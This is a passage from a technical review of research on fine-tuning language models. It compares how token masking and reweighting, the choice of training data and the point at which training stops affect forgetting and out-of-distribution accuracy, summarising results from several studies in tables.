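or 2% here, which leaves 13%. The studies below report only net changes in accuracy, so they understate forgetting whenever other answers improve.

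### Human-written answers and the model's own

In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on 374 Python exercises from MBPP, using LoRA. The training answers were human-written programs, the model's rewordings of them, or programs the model wrote itself. To get the self-written answers, they sampled 32 programs per exercise and kept the correct one with the lowest perplexity. Average perplexity was 4.83 for the human-written answers, 1.69 for the reworded ones and 1.16 for the self-written ones.

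| Training answers | MBPP (target) | MATH | ARC-Challenge (science) | GSM8K | BIRD (database queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.3 | 31.4 | 78.2 | 72.6 | 20.5 |
| Human-written | 57.9 | 23.3 | 59.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Reworded | 54.1 | 30.0 | 75.4 | 72.4 | 19.2 |
| Model's own | 61.6 | 33.4 | 79.2 | 78.4 | 20.0 |
| Human-written, unlikely tokens masked | 61.1 | 32.0 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 20.7 |

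Training on the human-written programs lowered the model's GSM8K score by 54 points, while training on its own programs raised it. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of mastery, because the model found a correct program for only 213 of the exercises and the rest were dropped. Whether the programs are correct seems to matter little for retention. In a further test, Llama scored 77.0% on GSM8K after training on its own incorrect programs and 77.3% after training on correct ones. On MBPP, it scored 56.1% with the incorrect programs and 60.6% with the correct ones.

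### Masking the unlikely tokens

The last row of the table uses all the exercises and their human-written answers, which separates the effect of wording from that of mastery. Wu, Tam and colleagues ran the base model over each answer once and masked every token with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so they masked tokens with a probability below 0.4, which made up 20–24% of the total. A masked token stays in the text as context for later tokens but adds nothing to the loss.

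Here is the rule applied to the earlier answer "It is Canberra."

| Token | Probability | Perplexity | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 1.7 | Yes |
| is | 0.90 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 10.0 | No |
| . | 0.80 | 1.3 | Yes |

The average loss drops from 0.79 to 0.28, but the model no longer trains on the one token that states the fact. In other answers, masking is harmless. One human-written MATH solution begins "Denote the roots", where Llama writes "Let" and then names them. If the rule masks "Denote", the model only misses learning a different wording.

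Masking unlikely tokens also protected Gemma 2 2B. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 58.5% to 19.3% after training on the human-written programs, but only to 56.4% with masking. Averaged over the four non-target tests, Gemma lost 38% of its original accuracy without masking, but only 9% in a control that masked a random quarter of the tokens, so most of Gemma's protection didn't depend on which tokens were masked. Random masking didn't protect Llama, which lost 40%, compared with 35% after ordinary training.

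Masking only the 6% of tokens with a probability below 0.001 cut Gemma's loss to 2.9%. In short Python programs, tokens this unlikely may be formatting quirks more often than programming ideas, though the study doesn't classify them. A lower learning rate also helped. Llama lost only 1.6% after training on the complete human-written answers at 1/200 of the usual rate, and its MBPP score was slightly above the base model's.

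The experiment is weak evidence on whether masking removes useful content, because neither kind of training improved the models much at the target task. After masked training, Llama solved 7 more of the 378 MBPP test problems than before, and Gemma's score did not change. Training on the full human-written programs made both models worse at the task.

### A new skill in the model's own words

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) chose a task on which their base models, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, both scored 0%. The models had to work out the original order of nine shuffled pieces of a photograph.

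They trained one copy of each model with GRPO. For SFT, they started from the original base model each time and trained it on either bare answers, answers with reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, or correct answers with reasoning sampled from the GRPO-trained model. These are the results for the 7B version.

| Training | Steps | Puzzles | RefCOCO (locating objects) | DocVQA (reading documents) | POPE (objects not in the image) | MMMU (college questions) |
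|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 86.2 | 51.3 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 86.0 | 50.0 |
| SFT, bare answers | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 | 22.4 |
| SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 74.1 | 46.1 |
| SFT, reasoning from the GRPO model | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 48.8 |

The three SFT models solved about the same number of puzzles but forgot very different amounts. GPT-4o's reasoning had much higher perplexity under the base model than the GRPO model's reasoning, and training on it lowered RefCOCO accuracy by 37.5 points, compared with 8.6 for the GRPO model's reasoning. Even the SFT model trained on the GRPO model's reasoning scored below the base model on all four older tasks, so the choice of training answers reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it.

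Some of the damage from the bare answers was a change of format. The model often replied to RefCOCO prompts with a plain list of numbers, as in the puzzles, instead of the labelled coordinates it had given before. It also scored 0.0% on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, which is worse than random guessing.

In a text-only repeat of the experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GRPO model's reasoning raised its accuracy on a new set of reasoning problems from 32.1% to 53.4%. Its accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 90%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, went from 80.6% to 80.0%. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's reasoning raised accuracy on the new problems to only 45.0% and lowered the IFEval score to 64.4%. The two sources differ in more than perplexity, and the study doesn't compare likely and unlikely answers from the same source. But the results show that a model can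 learn a new skill from text to which its base version assigns a fairly high probability.

Finding that text took 27,360 steps of reinforcement learning. A shorter run stopped GRPO after 5,472 steps, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles, and attached the correct answers to the model's own reasoning. SFT on this mixture taught the puzzles and preserved older abilities about as well as SFT on the text from the full run. Most of the attached answers must have differed from those the model would have given. Familiar reasoning therefore seems to protect other abilities even when the final answer is new, and masking unlikely tokens would probably have removed part of that answer.

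### Larger updates and conflicting ones

The usual argument is that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, so training on them changes the parameters more and is more likely to disturb other abilities. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) supports this with the finding that models whose pretraining included a small amount of target-domain data began fine-tuning with a lower loss on that domain, needed less adaptation and forgot less.

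Weight measurements only partly support the argument. Human-written programs moved Llama's LoRA weights a distance of 17.75, compared with 6.53 for the model's own programs and 0.55 with masking. But the reworded answers moved Gemma's weights slightly further than the human-written ones did, 5.78 against 5.69, and Gemma lost only 3% of its non-target accuracy with the reworded answers, compared with 38% with the human-written ones. Wu, Tam and colleagues also trained Llama on the unmasked programs with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, which held its weights to about the same distance as masking did. Llama still lost 11% of its non-target accuracy.

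The direction of an update could explain these cases. Let gᵤ be the gradient of the log-probability of a training example u, and gᵥ the same for a piece of older knowledge v. One small step of size η on u changes the log-probability of v by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(v) \approx \eta\; g_u \cdot g_v$$

If gᵥ is (1, 0), a training example with gradient (−0.1, 5) lowers log p(v) by 0.1η, while one with gradient (−2, 0) lowers it by 2η, even though its gradient is less than half as long.

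Swapping u and v doesn't change the product. Zhang, Dong and colleagues infer that if learning v made u more likely during pretraining, then learning u now should not make v less likely. This is a plausible reason to prefer low-perplexity answers, but it doesn't guarantee that they are safe, because the symmetry holds only for one small step and u may have become likely through pretraining text unrelated to v.

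### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) keeps every token but gives unlikely ones less weight. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol sg means the optimiser treats the weight as a fixed number. The slope then has magnitude p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p.

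| Token probability | Slope in plain SFT | Slope in DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

"Canberra" at 0.10 and "is" at 0.90 now have equal influence, and tokens near 0.50 have the most.

The derivation rewrites SFT as reinforcement learning on the model's own samples. A sample gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference, multiplied by a weight of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives that sample. Wu, Zhou and colleagues regard this weight as a cause of unstable training and poor generalisation, so DFT cancels it. However, a model draws an answer of probability 0.01 only about once in 100 samples, and the weight of 100 compensates for that. Removing the weight therefore means trusting the model's existing preferences.

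Training on 100,000 worked solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 21.3% to 37.2% with DFT, but only to 23.6% with plain SFT. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, plain SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%.

### Tasks that the base model finds unfamiliar

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied which tasks benefit from this weighting. They minimised −p for each token, which gives the same gradient as DFT, and ranked tasks by the average probability the base model assigns to the training tokens.

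| Task and base model | Average token probability | Before training | Plain SFT | −p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | About 0.50 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Words drawn in keyboard characters, Qwen2.5-7B | About 0.01 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In mathematics, masking tokens with a probability below 0.2 did as well as the weighting, with an average of 38.2%. The drawn words are the clearest case in which the model must learn the new skill from unlikely tokens. At a probability of 0.01, the weighting makes the gradient a hundred times smaller, so training barely moves the model toward the right answer. The similarity of its answers to the correct words also fell, from 44.9 to 10.2 on a scale of 0 to 100.

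Liu and colleagues describe this as a failure to beat plain SFT under distribution shift. The shift is between pretraining and the fine-tuning task. The model was trained and tested on the same kind of puzzle, so the result shows that weighting can block learning of an unfamiliar task, but not how it affects other abilities.

### Anchoring to the base model

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT can drift far from the base model, because tokens that gain probability also gain weight. Their variant, ASFT, adds a penalty:

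$$\text{loss}_{\text{ASFT}} = \text{loss}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here π_base and π_θ are the next-token distributions of the base model and the model being trained, and λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The table shows results with 10,000 training examples for LLaMA-2-7B on medicine and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Method | MedMCQA (ID) | Medical questions from MMLU (OOD) | Mathematics, five tests |
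|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 30.5 | 12.6 |
| Plain SFT | 33.3 | 33.5 | 16.7 |
| Plain SFT with KL penalty | 33.0 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| DFT | 31.2 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| ASFT | 40.5 | 46.4 | 28.8 |

The penalty doesn't help plain SFT, so ASFT's gains depend on both of its parts. Medical scores before training were not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, and better answer formatting may account for some of the 16-point rise on MMLU. DFT's weakness in medicine also depended on the amount of data. With 100,000 examples, it averaged 38.1% on three medical tests, compared with 35.7% for plain SFT.

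The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using ASFT to fine-tune a 744-billion-parameter model. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically study which abilities the method sacrifices, and a medical exam tests abilities close to those covered by medical training data.

### Uncertain and confident models

A token can be unlikely because the model spreads probability over many tokens or because it puts most of the probability on a different one. Entropy, the average of −log p over the model's predictions, is high in the first case and low in the second. Suppose the reference token has probability 0.05. The entropy is 3.00 if 19 other tokens have 0.05 each, and 0.20 if one other token has 0.95. Plain SFT and DFT each compute the same loss for the reference token in both cases.

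*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting mainly to the first case and gives less weight to tokens where the entropy is low. This avoids down-weighting tokens where the model's prediction is uncertain, such as an unfamiliar name, but it also weakens corrections. A model that confidently predicts "Sydney" as Australia's capital has low entropy at the token where it needs to learn "Canberra". *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) instead trains a specialist teacher model with extra weight on tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, because they may mark the facts and decisions it lacks.

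In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on abilities outside the training task. They fine-tuned on mathematics for one epoch with LoRA. The general score below is the average of MMLU-Pro, BBH and OpenBookQA (a set of science questions).

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, general | Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | Qwen3-4B-Base, general |
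|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 39.3 | 22.0 | 43.9 |
| Plain SFT | 21.9 | 41.0 | 20.0 | 48.2 |
| DFT | 37.5 | 41.0 | 34.7 | 45.6 |
| Entropy-adaptive | 22.7 | 41.7 | 19.8 | 48.4 |

Plain SFT raised the general average for both models, so there was no net forgetting for the other methods to prevent. DFT improved mathematics far more than plain SFT did, but its general score was no higher for one model and 2.6 points lower for the other. The entropy-adaptive method improved mathematics about as much as plain SFT and had slightly higher general scores.

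## Mastery compared with random choice, coverage and training length

In the factual-question experiments, random mixtures came within 0.2 points of the best single mastery tier. A subset chosen by mastery differs from the rest of the data in other ways, such as its topics, the variety of its prompts and how long a model takes to learn it. Any of these differences could produce a gain that researchers attribute to mastery.

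### Dataset cartography

The claim that training on a well-chosen part of a dataset can beat training on all of it on OOD tests is older than most work on fine-tuning chatbots. In 2020, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to choose among a few fixed labels, using four datasets. They ranked the examples by variability, which measures how much the probability the model gave to the correct label varied across epochs. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the third of the examples with the highest variability. For comparison, they trained other copies on the third with the lowest confidence and on a random third.

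In WinoGrande, the model decides which of two nouns fills a blank. In SNLI and MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. The OOD test sets were built separately for the same tasks, and one was designed to mislead models trained on the data from which QNLI was built. Each cell gives ID accuracy, then OOD accuracy.

| Training data | WinoGrande | SNLI | MultiNLI | QNLI |
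|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 / 86.0 | 92.0 / 61.8 | 90.2 / 65.0 | 93.7 / 81.7 |
| Random third | 73.3 / 85.6 | 91.3 / 60.4 | 89.8 / 64.6 | 92.7 / 78.3 |
| Lowest confidence | 77.9 / 87.2 | 91.8 / 62.0 | 89.5 / 65.3 | 93.3 / 83.3 |
| Highest variability | 78.7 / 87.6 | 92.2 / 63.5 | 90.1 / 66.9 | 93.8 / 83.9 |

On the OOD tests, RoBERTa scores 2.0 to 5.6 points higher when fine-tuned on the high-variability third of the data than on a random third, and 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than when fine-tuned on the full dataset. This is good evidence that the choice of examples mattered, not only their number. The SNLI and MultiNLI scores are the best of three runs, and the others are averages. A comparison with the base model would be of little use here, because RoBERTa can't perform these tasks before fine-tuning and so has no skill at them to lose.

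The low-confidence third also beats the random third on all four OOD tests, whereas Lu and colleagues found that images a model always gets wrong can lower OOD accuracy. The low-confidence third includes many examples besides those a classifier never learns, and few of the examples seem to be mislabeled. The error detector described earlier flagged about 3% of SNLI and 31 of WinoGrande's roughly 40,000 examples.

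Selecting examples by variability stopped working when the subsets became small. Trained on the most variable 17% of WinoGrande or less, the model never scored above chance, even after restarts, while random subsets failed only at 1%. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples made training succeed. The model then beat the random control on the ID test but did no better on the OOD test.

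### Five difficulty scores against random subsets

*Rethinking Data Selection* applies similar selection rules to language models that generate their answers. It tests five of the scores described earlier: perplexity, confidence, variability, variance of gradients (VoG) and pointwise V-usable information (PVI). For each score, the researchers trained on the hardest 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the data and compared the results with those from a random subset of the same size.

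The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, Social IQa asks about social situations, and CosmosQA asks about short narratives. They chose these sets because fine-tuning on all the data raised both models' accuracy by at least 10 points.

Random choice was often the best method and nearly always competitive. Variability did well on Social IQa for both models, and VoG was the best of the five scores on the other two sets, but no score consistently beat random choice. Most methods, including random choice, plateaued with half the data.

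The tests were the validation questions of the same three datasets, so all these results are in-distribution. They don't settle whether difficulty scores help on OOD tests, where high-variability examples had their largest advantage over random ones in three of the four older experiments. The researchers also always kept the hardest examples, so their results are evidence against choosing the hardest examples, but not against choosing the middle tiers that Ye and colleagues or Lu and colleagues recommend.

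### Measuring coverage

The researchers suspected that difficulty scores pick examples from a narrow part of the dataset. To test this, they ran each example through the base model and recorded the numbers that its last layer produces at the final token. Examples with similar content tend to produce similar numbers. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the examples into k clusters, and then compared the share of the full dataset in each cluster (P) with the share of the subset (Q). The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

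$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which distribution comes first, and it stays finite when the subset misses a cluster completely. A lower value means better coverage. Here is an invented dataset with three clusters.

| Data | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | JSD from full dataset |
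|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| Random subset | 48% | 33% | 19% | 0.0005 |
| Hardest examples | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.15 |

For the hardest examples, M is 30%, 25% and 45%. The two KL divergences from M are 0.148 and 0.155, which average 0.15. Because the result depends on k, the researchers averaged it over many values of k and ten random starts of the clustering.

Random subsets had the lowest average JSD at every subset size, for both models and all three datasets. Across methods and sizes, the Spearman correlation between JSD and accuracy ranged from −0.71 to −0.90, so subsets with better coverage tended to give higher accuracy.

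Subset size probably accounts for part of that correlation. Larger subsets usually give higher accuracy, and they can differ less from the full dataset. In the invented example, a subset with 75% of the data can't have a JSD above 0.08 however it is chosen, while a subset with 1% can reach 0.42. A correlation across sizes would therefore be negative even if coverage itself had no effect on accuracy. Correlations within each size would be more informative, but the paper reports only the combined ones. The researchers leave causality to future work.

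### One example from each cluster

If coverage is what matters, selecting for it directly should work at least as well as random choice. The researchers tested this by dividing the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they wanted to keep, then drawing one example at random from each cluster. To keep 1% of 50,000 examples, they would make 500 clusters.

On the three question sets, this method did about as well as random choice, and its accuracy rose more steadily with subset size. Choosing the example with the highest perplexity in each cluster brought no improvement and lowered accuracy for some small subsets. D² pruning, an existing method that balances difficulty against diversity, did worse than random choice on CommonsenseQA and CosmosQA when the subsets were small.

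The researchers expected a larger benefit on more varied data because a random subset of a uniform dataset already has good coverage. They took 50,000 examples from the Tülu 3 mixture, which covers many domains, and fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on subsets of them. Each cell below gives the score for random choice, then for one example per cluster. HumanEval is a set of Python problems, scored by success within ten attempts.

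| Share of data | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.9 / 61.6 | 47.4 / 48.6 | 30.8 / 30.5 |
| 5% | 61.2 / 62.6 | 48.8 / 48.8 | 36.5 / 31.8 |
| 10% | 61.6 / 62.7 | 48.5 / 49.6 | 31.1 / 34.9 |
| 15% | 61.9 / 62.1 | 49.6 / 48.9 | 36.4 / 39.6 |
| 25% | 61.7 / 62.6 | 48.2 / 48.4 | 37.5 / 40.2 |
| 100% | 62.2 | 48.5 | 45.9 |

On average, the cluster method leads by 0.9 points on MMLU, 0.4 on BBH and 0.9 on HumanEval. Only the MMLU lead appears at every size. HumanEval has 164 problems, and the difference there ranges from −4.7 to +3.8 points, so noise could account for much of it. Training on any of the subsets also gives a much lower HumanEval score than training on the full 50,000 examples, so leaving data out hurt coding performance.

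At 1%, some difficulty scores did much worse than random selection. The 500 examples with the highest perplexity gave 11.5% on BBH and 6.5% on HumanEval, against 47.4% and 30.8% for random ones. A developer with a very small data budget therefore has good reason to avoid the most extreme examples. However, the experiment is limited evidence about distribution shift, because Tülu 3 is broad enough to contain questions like those in all three tests. Without scores for the base model, we also can't tell whether a selection method improved accuracy or just reduced it less than the others did.

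### Clusters of loss curves

*SMALLTOLARGE (S2L)* (Yang, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) also samples from clusters, but it groups examples by how their loss changes during training instead of by content. It trains a small model on the whole dataset, records the model's loss on each example at regular intervals and clusters the resulting curves. It then takes equal numbers of examples from every cluster, as far as the cluster sizes allow.

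Suppose the clusters have 4, 20 and 100 examples and the budget is 30. An equal share would be 10 each, but the first cluster has only 4, so S2L takes all 4 and splits the remaining 26 equally between the two larger clusters. The subset has 4, 13 and 13 examples, whereas a random draw would have about 1, 5 and 24. S2L therefore gives rare learning patterns much more weight than they have in the dataset, while coverage as measured by JSD is higher when the subset keeps the original proportions.

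Yang and colleagues used a 70-million-parameter model to select training data from MathInstruct, a set of 262,040 mathematics examples, and fine-tuned the related Pythia-410M on the selected data. Every run had the same number of updates, so a run on 30,000 examples went through them about 26 times. The table gives averages over three in-distribution and three out-of-distribution tests. The out-of-distribution tests are other mathematics datasets, so the shift is fairly mild.

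| Training examples | Random, ID | S2L, ID | Random, OOD | S2L, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 8.2 | 14.9 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 50,000 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 9.9 | 16.9 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 18.3 | 14.7 | 22.0 |

The base model averages 4.6% on the ID tests and 2.1% on the OOD tests, and full-data training reaches 14.3% and 16.8%. With 50,000 examples or more, S2L beats the base model, full-data training and an equal-size random control on the OOD average. Few selection methods beat all three. However, the base model could hardly do the task, so fine-tuning had little ability to damage and could teach the model a lot, including how to present an answer.

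A rule that keeps only examples of medium perplexity averaged 8.0% on the OOD tests with 30,000 examples, less than random choice. Spreading the subset across different loss curves worked better here than concentrating on one level of difficulty. But the clusters also differed in format, with one containing multiple-choice questions and another containing reading passages that call for a short program. Yang and colleagues also found that S2L did better when they ran it separately on each of MathInstruct's source datasets, so the benefit may come as much from balancing formats and sources as from balancing mastery.

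The advantage over full-data training was smaller for Phi-2, a stronger model with 2.7 billion parameters. Phi-2 averaged 54.8% on the ID tests after training on 50,000 selected examples and 55.1% after training on the full dataset. Yang and colleagues report neither OOD scores nor a random control for Phi-2.

### Fixed prompts and bare answers

Other researchers explain poor OOD accuracy without reference to mastery. Much of this work responds to Chu and colleagues, who compared SFT with reinforcement learning in 2025 and summed up the result as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Their tasks included the card game described earlier, in which face cards have different values in training and testing.

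In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the failure to generalize to prompts that never change during training. Besides the card game, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then tested them with prompts that assigned other names to the moves, such as 1 for up. Qwen's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

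To see what had gone wrong, they kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. Qwen was correct 93% of the time under this scoring. It could still solve the puzzles, but it no longer used the part of the prompt that had always been the same.

Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts. Each Sokoban example used four random words for the moves, with their meanings stated in the prompt, and the card examples used several values for the face cards. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with chains of thought. To get these, they trained Qwen3-8B on each task with reinforcement learning, sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. The table below gives Qwen2.5-7B's success rates in percent, and the two middle columns are averages of three tests each.

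| Training | Sokoban, ID | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger or with two boxes | Cards, new face values | Cards, five instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 98 | 0 | 39 | 6 | 0 |
| Bare answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 | 7 | 1 |
| Chains of thought | 100 | 58 | 46 | 86 | 26 |
| Chains of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 57 | 89 | 29 |
| GRPO | 90 | 67 | 27 | 80 | 22 |

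Varied prompts fix the failure on renamed moves but don't help with harder puzzles. For the card game with new face values, chains of thought account for most of the improvement. Remapping a king to 13 introduces a number that never occurred in training, so the model has to do new arithmetic as well as read the rule.

Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average over these same tests, which inflates all the scores. The table is also weak evidence that SFT is better than GRPO. GRPO began after only ten steps of SFT, and Llama's GRPO run reached just 43% on the in-distribution version of Sokoban. The chains of thought also came from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

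The experiments did not measure mastery, but renaming the moves does not change the puzzles, so the first two rows hold mastery nearly constant. The rise from 0% to 88% therefore can't come from choosing easier puzzles. The chain-of-thought data are less well controlled, because a problem is dropped if all 16 sampled solutions are wrong.

The base models also rarely earned any reward on these tasks before fine-tuning, so a filter like Difficulty-Curated SFT, which removes examples a model always fails, might have discarded much of the training data. Some of those failures may have been formatting errors. Even so, the results show that training on problems a model can't yet solve doesn't have to harm its OOD accuracy.

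### Solution methods missing from the data

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* points to a different gap in SFT data, which lacks the rarer methods of solving a problem. Its researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned new copies of the base model on solutions to the same problems, written either by the GRPO-trained model or by the larger Qwen3-14B. The OOD score, an average over 12 tests in other areas such as science, planning and Chinese exams, was 33.8% for the base model and 43.8% after GRPO.

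| Source of the SFT solutions | One per problem | Eight per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% GRPO-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With eight solutions per problem, SFT catches up with GRPO. The mixture's lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that it is better, given standard errors of about 0.4 on each score.

To explain the improvement, the researchers had another model label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 categories such as "parity arguments" and "Vieta's formulas". Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on the OOD tests. As a control, the researchers trained a model on solutions that used only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, it used rare methods in 40 correct answers, compared with 108 for a model trained on unrestricted solutions.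 However, they don't report the control's accuracy, and a model without a rare method may solve the same question another way.

The source of the solutions seems to matter more than the number of methods. Qwen3-14B's solutions also covered more rare methods as the dataset grew, but the OOD average rose by only 1.8 points, compared with 5.0 for the GRPO-trained model's solutions. This fits the earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on text to which they already assign high probability.

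Much of GRPO's lead in the one-solution experiment comes from two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score around 10%, but the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, probably because its answers were not in the format the grader required. Without these two tests, the averages are 37.5% for the base model, 44.7% for GRPO, 43.2% for SFT on the GRPO-trained model's solutions and 41.7% for SFT on Qwen3-14B's. GRPO's lead over the two SFT models shrinks from 5.1 and 8.9 points to 1.5 and 3.0, and both SFT models score clearly above the base model.

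Mastery changed as the dataset grew. One intermediate dataset contained as many correct solutions to each problem as the model had found during GRPO, so a problem solved in all eight attempts appeared eight times and one never solved was left out. The full dataset, with eight solutions per problem, added about 98,600 incorrect solutions to 39,600 correct ones. In a separate comparison, dropping the problems that the model never solved during GRPO improved OOD reasoning and left mathematics performance about the same. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' filter and means that part of the benefit credited to scale could come from a shift in mastery.

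The paper also includes a proof for a one-layer model and problems that each have K solution methods. After SFT, the model can handle OOD problems that need a particular method if that method makes up at least 1/log K of the training solutions. If the method's share is 1/K or less, the model answers those problems correctly at most half the time. With 138 methods, these thresholds would be about 20% and 0.7%, and no more than four methods could reach the higher one. The proof shows how SFT can neglect rare methods, but it doesn't explain why a larger dataset would fix the problem, since drawing more solutions from the same source doesn't change the shares on average.

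### Stopping too late

All of these comparisons also depend on when training stops. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested models throughout SFT on the card game and two other tasks. OOD accuracy on the card game peaked at checkpoint 140 for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, which was trained to checkpoint 1,100, and at checkpoint 120 for Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained to checkpoint 800. The Llama model had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50, so format alone doesn't explain why its OOD accuracy rose after that.

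Meanwhile, accuracy on the ID test kept rising and the ID loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only those numbers would have seen no reason to stop training. Reinforcement learning restored some of the lost OOD accuracy, but rarely raised it above the earlier peak.

Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with Open-R1, a public set of reasoning data.

| Checkpoint | 7B, ID | 7B, OOD | 3B, ID | 3B, OOD |
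|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best OOD score during SFT | 59.7 | 55.3 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| End of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 54.6 | 50.8 | 43.6 |

Choosing the best checkpoint by its OOD score somewhat exaggerates the later drop. Most of the 7B model's drop was on tests of things other than reasoning. It lost 9.2 points on the instruction-following test IFEval, 7.5 on TruthfulQA and 4.4 on a safety test, but only 1.1 to 1.4 points on each of three knowledge and reasoning tests. The published MMLU-Pro scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests a sample of 70 questions. If so, the 7B model's 1.4-point loss on MMLU-Pro is a single question. The table doesn't include scores for the base models, so it doesn't show whether the models were worse after fine-tuning than before it.

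### Stopping too early

Ren, Wang and colleagues describe the opposite risk in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026). They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought written by Qwen3-32B and verified by an automatic checker. After one pass through the data, accuracy on several OOD tests had barely risen or had fallen, but by the end of eight passes it was higher than before training.

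The table shows results for Qwen3-14B-Base. AIME is the ID test here, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The first three trained models received 640 updates each.

| Training | AIME | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| 20,480 examples, eight passes | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| About 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 73.6 | 63.4 |
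| 20,480 examples, one pass | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 70.5 | 59.8 |
| Same 20,480 problems, final solutions only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Same 20,480 problems, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |

These are large OOD gains over the base model rather than just smaller losses. With the number of updates held equal, eight passes through an eighth of the data also do better than one pass through all of it. The coverage results would suggest the opposite, as would an experiment in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* in which repeating fewer solutions gave lower OOD accuracy than using more solutions once. The results may differ because a model needs several passes to learn long chains of thought from another model, but not to learn solutions from its own GRPO-trained version.

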